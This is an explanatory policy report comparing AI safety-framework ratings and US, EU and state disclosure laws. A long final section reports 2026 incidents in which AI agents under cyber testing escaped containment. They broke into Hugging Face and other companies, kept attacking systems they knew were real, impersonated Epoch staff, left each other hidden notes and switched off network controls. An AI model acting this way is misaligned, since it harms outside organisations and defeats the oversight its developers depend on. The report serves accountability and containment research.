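| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) | Written commitments in 12 safety frameworks | Researchers, on 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic first with 34%, Cohere last with 8% |
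| *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) | Public documentation for 50 models | Three language models, by majority vote | xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80% |
| *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) | A company's wider safety practice, in six domains | Reviewers | Anthropic first, Mistral last |

For the first study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion and gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement, so others can check all 780 judgements. The median company scored 18%, and Anthropic scored 34%. The researchers scored what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than it writes, so the scores don't measure how safe a company is.

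Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best performer on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 80% on audits and 10% on thresholds, and another scores 10% and 80%, each averages 45% with equal weights, but the ceiling is 80%. The actual ceiling was 54%, three times the median. Companies could improve a great deal by copying practices that a competitor has already accepted, which makes it harder to argue that those practices are unrealistic.

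The gap was widest in governance (the rules on who decides and who checks the decision), where the ceiling was 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Google DeepMind later added a three-sentence description of its governance to version 3.1 of its framework, stating that responsibilities are "clearly defined" without saying who holds any of them.

The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues want companies to list and explain the changes in each revision, so that outsiders can tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Version 3.1 of Google's framework ends with a list of changes but gives few reasons for them.

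In the second study, *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) built software that searches for public information on each model. Three language models then rate the documentation on each topic as detailed, superficial or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it every month. The researchers also examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They found 947 different section titles, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, which helps explain why cards are hard to compare by hand.

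The Atlas weights safety heavily, giving 25 of its 100 points to safety evaluation and 20 to critical risks such as CBRN and cyber attacks. But a company can earn 4 points for describing its model's architecture, the same as for reporting on deception and one fewer than for CBRN. The score depends on how much detail a company gives, so a weak test described in great detail can still score well. The paper counts 23 subsections but lists 36 in its scoring table, so its totals may be unreliable.

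The rankings differ most on xAI. In the Atlas, xAI is among the leaders. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it fell from fourth to seventh and, like DeepSeek and Mistral, received a failing grade. Both results can be right. xAI's model cards cover many of the topics that the Atlas gives credit for, including refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks, which come from abilities that can be used for both harmless and harmful ends. The Institute's reviewers also consider matters that can't be judged from a model card alone, such as a company's governance and research. The dates also differ. The Atlas examined Grok 4.1 in 2025, and the Index came out in July 2026.

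Anthropic ranks first or close to first in all three studies. This is some evidence that its disclosure is better than its competitors', but the studies don't independently confirm each other, because all three give companies credit for putting a lot in writing. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the top grade in five of its six domains. OpenAI came first in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with various outside testers. The risk assessment grade is therefore more useful than the overall grade for judging how well a company tests its models.

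The May 2024 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index used information that developers gave its researchers directly, as Mamirov and colleagues explain. The Atlas counts only what anyone can find online, so a company that answers researchers' questions but publishes little could do well in Stanford's index and badly in the Atlas. Stanford's method can reveal facts that would otherwise stay hidden, while the Atlas is closer to what a hospital or regulator would find when looking up a model.

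### Models that stay inside the company

These comparisons cover only models that the public knows about. Most safety reports accompany a launch, so a model that a company uses only internally may never get one. Such a model can still cause harm, for example if it sabotages research, weakens the company's security or is stolen.

A company can use a model extensively before publishing its safety report, even if it later releases the model. Google's engineers were already using Argon to debug software and move large codebases when the company announced it, before the safety report was out, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. A team of Argon agents had also found and applied ways to save memory across Google's data centres, freeing more than 300 tebibytes.

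Google's framework requires approval for high-risk internal use once a model has reached a threshold for AI research or for stealth. Google DeepMind counts building security infrastructure and automating AI research as high-risk. But Google commits to a full assessment only before a model's first external release, and sets no equivalent deadline for a model used only internally. It says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well test such models early. If it doesn't, nobody will know that a model has reached the threshold that requires approval.

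In November 2026, Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees said that the companies' next models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control in internal tests. They also said that some of the models might never be released to the public. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories.

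Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such a policy. OpenAI told Axios that its safety requirements could delay releases, and it had already postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet them. Anthropic said it had delayed a stage of training to strengthen safety, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risks.

Anthropic is right about that, so a decision not to release a model shouldn't end the duty to report on it. At present, the public may first learn what an unreleased model can do from its achievements. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with help from a research version of Claude. The maintainers of the proof-checking system Lean and its mathematics library said they had formally verified the proof. Their check establishes that the mathematics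 is correct, but not whether the model respects its limits.

Outside testers can fill only part of the gap because their agreements may stop them from publishing results on such models, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does. Periodic risk reports, like those Anthropic has committed to publishing, are better suited because their dates don't depend on a launch. A company could state in them how many of its unreleased models are more capable than its best public one, what work they do and which thresholds it has tested them against, without naming the models or describing how it built them.

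## What laws and public pledges require

California requires the largest developers to send state officials confidential reports on the risks of models they use internally. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Both states also set a deadline for the public safety report on a new model. In California, a large company that launches a model and publishes its report weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, now risks a fine.

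### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). New York copied most of it when it amended its RAISE Act, whose text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which added an audit requirement, the first in any state, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

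| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted version of each audit |
| Sent to officials | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Incident reports; audit results |
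| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

In California and New York, a developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it releases the model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card or model card counts if it contains this information. A summary is enough, so the developer doesn't have to publish the number of attempts, the tools or the score that would have changed its verdict.

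The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than what most safety frameworks cover. It is limited to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage, in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyber attack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Harmful manipulation and helping a human hacker, the danger behind Google's cyber threshold, don't obviously fit any of the three. Google's chapters on these subjects therefore go further than the two laws seem to require.

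Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why, which amounts to a basic redaction log.

Every three months, large developers must also send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while a New York developer needs the state's agreement. Both states exempt these summaries from public records requests.

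New York gives its officials more power than California does. A large developer can't operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, and each day without one can cost it $1,000. The new office that enforces the law can consider adding publication requirements by regulation. But the amended law has much lower penalties than the original, which allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

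In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and checks whether it has followed its own framework, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The company must publish the audit summary and redacted report within 30 days. Law firms describe the start dates slightly differently. Wilson Sonsini says the framework requirement also starts in 2028, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* mentions only "certain obligations", including the audit, as starting then.

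### What counts as a breach

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large developer can be fined for four things:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow its own framework

The laws set no standard for how safe a model must be or how well a company must test it. A developer that runs a weak test and describes it honestly breaks no rule unless it promised a better test in its framework. The ban on false statements has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

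The fourth breach matters most for stress testing, because it turns a company's own promises into legal duties. It also gives its lawyers a reason to make those promises vague. A prosecutor would struggle to prove, for example, that Google had failed to manage risk "as appropriate". A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification at least gives outsiders something to dispute. Stelling and colleagues found such justifications missing when companies revised their frameworks.

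SB 53 also protects employees who report problems if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer can't use a contract to stop them from reporting a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These provisions don't cover statements to the press, so they would not settle the complaint of Google DeepMind's British staff about contracts that forbid public criticism.

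### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model (including with adversarial testing), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The details are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act, but must show that it complies in some other way.

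A signatory sends its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. By the time it puts a model on the European market, it must also send a Model Report with its risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The AI Office gets much more information than an American state does, but the public may get less, because signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

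A developer that breaches the Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $3 billion. California could seek at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.001% of that revenue. A fine that small could still damage a company's reputation, but it would be less than the company would lose by delaying a profitable launch by a day.

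### Pledges

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI promised to publish safety frameworks before the next international AI summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set limits above which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Publishing no framework would be a clear breach. Their promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments is harder to enforce because it has exceptions for security and sensitive commercial information.

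No regulator can punish a company simply for breaching the Seoul commitments or the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that ignores either one risks criticism from governments, customers and its own staff.

The state laws may give the pledges some indirect force. If a large developer falsely claimed to be keeping a pledge about catastrophic risk, the claim could count as a misleading statement about how it manages that risk. California's Attorney General could then act on the false claim but not on the broken pledge, so a company that openly abandoned its pledge would face no such action.

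### A flagship model released in January 2027

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU's code releases a new flagship model in the United States and Europe on Wednesday 20 January 2027. It learned on 1 October 2026 that training would pass the EU's threshold. It reports to the states at the end of each quarter, and it changes its framework on the day of the launch.

| Date | California | New York | EU |
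|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2026 | – | – | Notice to the Commission that the model will pass the threshold |
| 1 January 2027 | Framework already public | Framework public; disclosure statement filed | Framework already with the AI Office |
| 20 January | Public report on the model | Public report on the model | Model Report to the AI Office; public summary of training data; technical documents ready for officials and for companies that build on the model |
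| 10 February | – | – | Latest date for the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts a delay and the company has sent an interim one |
| 19 February | Changed framework and justification public | The same | – |
| 31 March | Confidential summary of risk from internal use | The same | – |
| 20 July | – | – | Updated Model Report, normally due every six months for a company's most capable models |

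A developer could meet the January duty in both states with one public document, and probably in Illinois as well. The EU's Model Report takes more work to prepare, but much of its content would come from the same tests.

Incident reports are harder to coordinate because the deadlines differ. A company that discovers a critical incident has three days to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. The EU's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A company would probably prepare for the shortest deadline and send every authority the same facts.

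The law is less clear about staged releases. Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google's release of Argon to cyber defenders before its full safety report may or may not count as deployment. No report was due yet if the defenders were mainly evaluating the model, but one probably was if they were mainly using it to find flaws in their own software. In that case, a short model card with the required summaries would have been enough. Companies now release their strongest models in stages, so California should say which reading it accepts.

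### Enforcement so far

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that it had not applied. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework called for those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

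The case shows how much a company's wording matters. An Attorney General who took it up would first have to establish what OpenAI had promised, and then whether it had kept that promise. Outsiders can raise such a complaint, but only the Attorney General can go to court to seek the penalty.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing its safety results. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The letter put public pressure on the company, but nobody had the power to rule on whether it had broken its pledge.

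California officials must publish anonymised, combined information about critical incidents every year, beginning in January 2027. New York's first such report is due a year later. These reports should show whether companies are using the reporting system, though readers won't know which company had which incident.

### Bills that would override the states

Congress can override (preempt) state AI laws but has not yet done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already displace some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information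 Center (EPIC) objects that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Unless a court decides otherwise, a developer that ignored SB 53 because of the order would be taking a considerable risk.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require outside evaluations and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The original version would have stopped states from placing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

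On 16 October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require developers to publish frameworks and reports on new models, undergo outside evaluation and report incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would therefore still publish safety reports, and the dispute is mostly about who would check them and who could stop a dangerous model.

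| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Stopping a model | The Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge |
| New federal standards | Broad power to make rules | Almost none |
| State law | No new duties in the three areas | Overridden in the same areas; states also can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

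Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would not also have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could act only against an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, and would have to explain why no alternative would prevent the harm.

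Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI viewed the draft more favourably, calling it "pretty reasonable" and praising its terms on evaluators' access to information, as thezvi quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also understood why a company might want limits on emergency powers if it didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. In June, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But Bullock warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. This is a serious flaw because the draft lets companies pay their evaluators directly. The only limit on payment that Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* mentions is that it couldn't depend on the result.

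Requiring a judge's approval to block a model is a reasonable protection against political abuse. But it is unreasonable to list only the harms of blocking the model, because the judge should also weigh the harms of allowing it.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June policy framework that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless there was a strong federal law. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, argued that the draft was in places weaker than existing state laws, including on internal use and reporting deadlines, and so did not meet Anthropic's condition.

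Anthropic responded within days. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices and that it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the part on state law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes his statement at length. In the statement, Cimino said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He still favoured common federal standards for publishing test results and reporting incidents, so even the revised draft would probably replace the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

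### One national rule or several

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that companies need the same rules in all 50 states. He warns that states could define AI products differently and that compliance costs would fall most heavily on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption.

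These arguments are stronger for AI law in general than for safety reports. The main duties in the three state laws apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and one report can satisfy several states. California can accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reporting. Illinois can do the same for incident reporting, audits and risk reduction, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A better reason for a national rule is that a catastrophe would cross state borders, and a federal agency could combine public reports with secret intelligence that no state has.

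Supporters of state rules reply that Congress has been slow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a federal proposal to block state action for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The record so far supports him. In less than a year after California passed SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to report incidents, New York set a 72-hour deadline and Illinois added an audit requirement. A national rule modelled on SB 53 in 2025 would have included neither improvement.

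The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. On 19 November Trahan proposed that the bill set a minimum, so that states could keep laws that protect people better. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her party will control both chambers of Congress from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that a divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

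A federal minimum would keep the states' improvements and cover residents of every other state too. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which law protects people better. That is easy for deadlines, such as 72 hours and 15 days, but much harder when one law requires a yearly audit of a company's own promises, as in Illinois, and the other requires a federally licensed organisation to evaluate its models.

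## Reporting accidents that happen during tests

To measure how well a model attacks computer systems, testers have to let it attack some, so they need containment, which means barriers between the model and systems outside the test. In 2026 containment failed several times, and models under test broke into outside organisations or tried to. Some of those organisations didn't notice until the tester told them.

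| Tested model and those affected | Event | The party responsible found out | Those affected heard from it | Public disclosure | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models; Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI followed on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models; three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic could not reach one of them | 30 July | Anthropic |
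| A Meta model | Not stated | Late July | Not stated | Early August | Meta |
| Google's Gemini; three companies | May | Late July | Date not stated | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| Gemini 4 Argon, in tests by Trajectory Labs; Epoch AI | From 20 October | 21 October at the latest | 21 October | By 16 November | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI |

Some sources give only a month, so some of the delays below are ranges.

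| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to notice | From event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 days | Same day | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, earliest break-ins | 85–114 days | 3 days | 91–120 days |
| Google | About 8–13 weeks | Not stated | 110–140 days |
| Trajectory Labs | A day or less | Within a day | 27 days or less |

Where the dates are public, the testers told those affected within three days of finding out. Most of the delay came before anyone responsible for the test had noticed. Google is the exception, because it had known for about seven weeks when the newspaper report came out.

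Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* calls "who knew, and when" the question most likely to matter after an incident. Relying on early press reports, the law firm estimated that OpenAI took roughly a week after its agents escaped to realise it was responsible. OpenAI's later technical report dates the agents' first internet access in that episode to 8 July, which makes the gap 12 days.

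### What the agents did

OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test with safeguards switched off, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its production systems using exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws. METR (2026) investigated the episode with Redwood Research and described how a typical agent came across an unsanctioned message board before joining the attack.

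Anthropic's models were looking for hidden data in simulated networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins by three different models:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, and carried on.
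- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The model had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* reports that Gemini guessed a password at one company and used credentials from a public repository at the other two. Google says the model stopped in all three cases.

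Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested how Argon would handle an impossible task. It told agents never to give up looking for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website. Epoch noticed, set up a decoy and gave the agents a way to message its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports 36,411 requests to the decoy in three hours and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees.

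The instruction never to stop makes this a poor guide to how often Argon misbehaves in ordinary use. Epoch also did not verify which model was involved, as AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* points out, so the identification depends on Trajectory Labs.

### How containment failed

Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, warns against treating the summer's cases as repeats of the same escape. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, but the tests behind the Anthropic and Google cases had no barrier because someone had left internet access open. Trajectory Labs let its agents use the internet and relied on the model to behave.

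OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal server. Agents in separate test runs left each other notes on this server, which they could do because many runs shared one login. They also found flaws in the server that let them reach the internet.

OpenAI's technical report lists several occasions on which staff could have stopped the agents earlier. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July,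 but agents reached the internet again the next day.

Irregular, an outside firm that runs simulated attacks for developers, supplied the environment that had the open connection in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's prompt said there was no internet access, and Anthropic blames the mismatch on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm had picked a fictional company name without noticing that it matched a real web domain.

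Test runs that accidentally reach real organisations are very hard to find by reading transcripts. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had done so, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would need to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. These runs are also hard for automated monitors to detect, because almost everything the model does in a hacking test looks suspicious.

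Monitoring network connections would be a better alarm than monitoring the agent's behaviour. In an environment that should be sealed, any outside connection is a fault, whatever the agent is doing with it. This monitoring would probably have exposed Irregular's open connection at once. It would have worked less well at OpenAI, where the traffic left through a server that was supposed to fetch software from outside.

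Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet and a test without it would understate the danger. This is a real drawback of sealing a test, though a copy of the target website can reduce it. Trajectory Labs and Epoch switched to a copy after 20 October, but it was on a network that still led to the real site. On 23 October some agents recognised it as a copy and found their way back to the original. Trajectory Labs blocked one route after another, and agents got around each block.

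Trajectory Labs later put agents in an environment with no network and a mock control that appeared to keep them offline. The agents switched it off in all three complete runs. The real barrier therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all tests on 2 November. The Chinese news site ITHome reports that Trajectory Labs admitted it had started without Epoch's consent and had relied too heavily on Argon's built-in safeguards, and that it now advises full isolation even for public models and for tests unrelated to hacking.

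Trajectory Labs' agents also used a shared store of software packages to post messages to each other. OpenAI had described nearly the same weakness in a public report two months earlier, so publishing an accident report doesn't prevent a repeat unless other testers act on it.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect more incidents like OpenAI's as agents become more capable, even with stronger security. Testers therefore also have reason to tell a model exactly which systems it may attack. Anthropic thinks that stating this clearly would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its tests.

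### How openly the companies reported

Hugging Face published first, within days of detecting the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model was behind the attack and had not finished checking whether customer data was affected. Usefully for other victims, it also reports that commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a model it could run itself.

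OpenAI (2026) followed with its own report on 21 July, a day after linking itself to the attack on Hugging Face. It described its test environment as "highly isolated" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. It did not say that agents had been reaching the internet from its research environment since May, or how it had discovered its role in the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the discovery from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while responding to the attack.

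OpenAI corrected and extended its account in dated updates. On 28 July, for example, it disclosed that agents had also used four accounts on other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a sign of bad reporting, but that making them silently would be. He is right, because a company that publishes early will get some things wrong, and waiting for certainty would delay the report.

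On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR took no payment, though it accepted credits worth about $400,000 to run experiments on OpenAI's models. METR and Redwood mostly examined events from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis did not cover the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat.

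Readers have independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the warning. This gap is serious because the most damaging facts in OpenAI's report concern the staff's response. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate its existence or significance on 5 and 6 July. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

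Anthropic looked for accidents without waiting for a complaint, and published six days after finding them. It described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the research model that stopped, but much less so for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking systems it knew were real. On 30 July, Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all transcripts. A month later, it still described the review as planned.

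Google did not disclose its case before The Wall Street Journal reported it. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, then said that the model had accessed websites "it thought were part of the test" and that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped." Irregular's spokesperson suggested that the case was not new, saying that it "does not represent a materially separate incident", according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

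The cause may have been the same, but Google's customers could not have known from Anthropic's post that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. If Gemini stopped each time, as Google says, it behaved fairly well compared with Opus 4.7, which makes Google's silence harder to understand. Neither newspaper account specifies the version of Gemini, how long it had access, or whether it copied any data.

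Irregular waited for its customers to comment before publishing, out of respect for their processes. A supplier has little choice about this, but it meant that the public learned about one firm's faulty environment one developer at a time. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The evaluations were never sealed* (2026) counted five incidents involving Irregular by 6 August, across three developers. One of them was OpenAI, which had disclosed a separate case on 4 August. Google's case was not yet public.

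The accounts also differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the issue to one, while Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular focuses on the case of the shared company name, so someone who read only its post would underestimate the problem.

Accidents also happen in government tests. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a routine cyber test in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet.

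Other activity became public only because outsiders looked for it. In early September, Reuters documented thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, using an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers then kept finding more such sites. The list of five cases in the table is therefore probably incomplete.

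### What a good accident report contains

A timeline should give the dates when the accident began, when the tester discovered it, when those affected learned of it and when the public did. Without all four, readers can't tell slow detection from slow disclosure. An account of the cause has to cover the model, the test environment and the staff, because fixing problems in one may not fix problems in the others.

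The report should also include how the tester noticed the accident. If a routine alarm caught it, similar accidents would probably have set off the alarm too. If the tester learned of it from a victim or by luck, others may well have gone unnoticed. The report should list what remains unknown, so readers can see which conclusions may change. It should also separate the changes a company has made from those it intends to make, with a date for each.

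| Item | OpenAI's technical report | Anthropic's post |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Times to the minute for most events from 20 April to 20 July | Exact dates for the review; only "April" for the earliest break-ins |
| Cause | Impossible tasks, persistent agents, messages between agents, flaws in the software server | Internet access left open by mistake; a prompt that said there was none |
| How the company noticed | An alert on 19 July, then contact with Hugging Face; earlier alerts that did not stop the tests | A search of old runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
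| What remains unknown | Says its review of its own response continues | Has not reached one victim; warns against firm conclusions from three cases |
| What changed | Many completed repairs; new rules for escalating warnings still in preparation | Stopped cyber tests on 23 July; promises more monitoring and supplier checks, with no dates |

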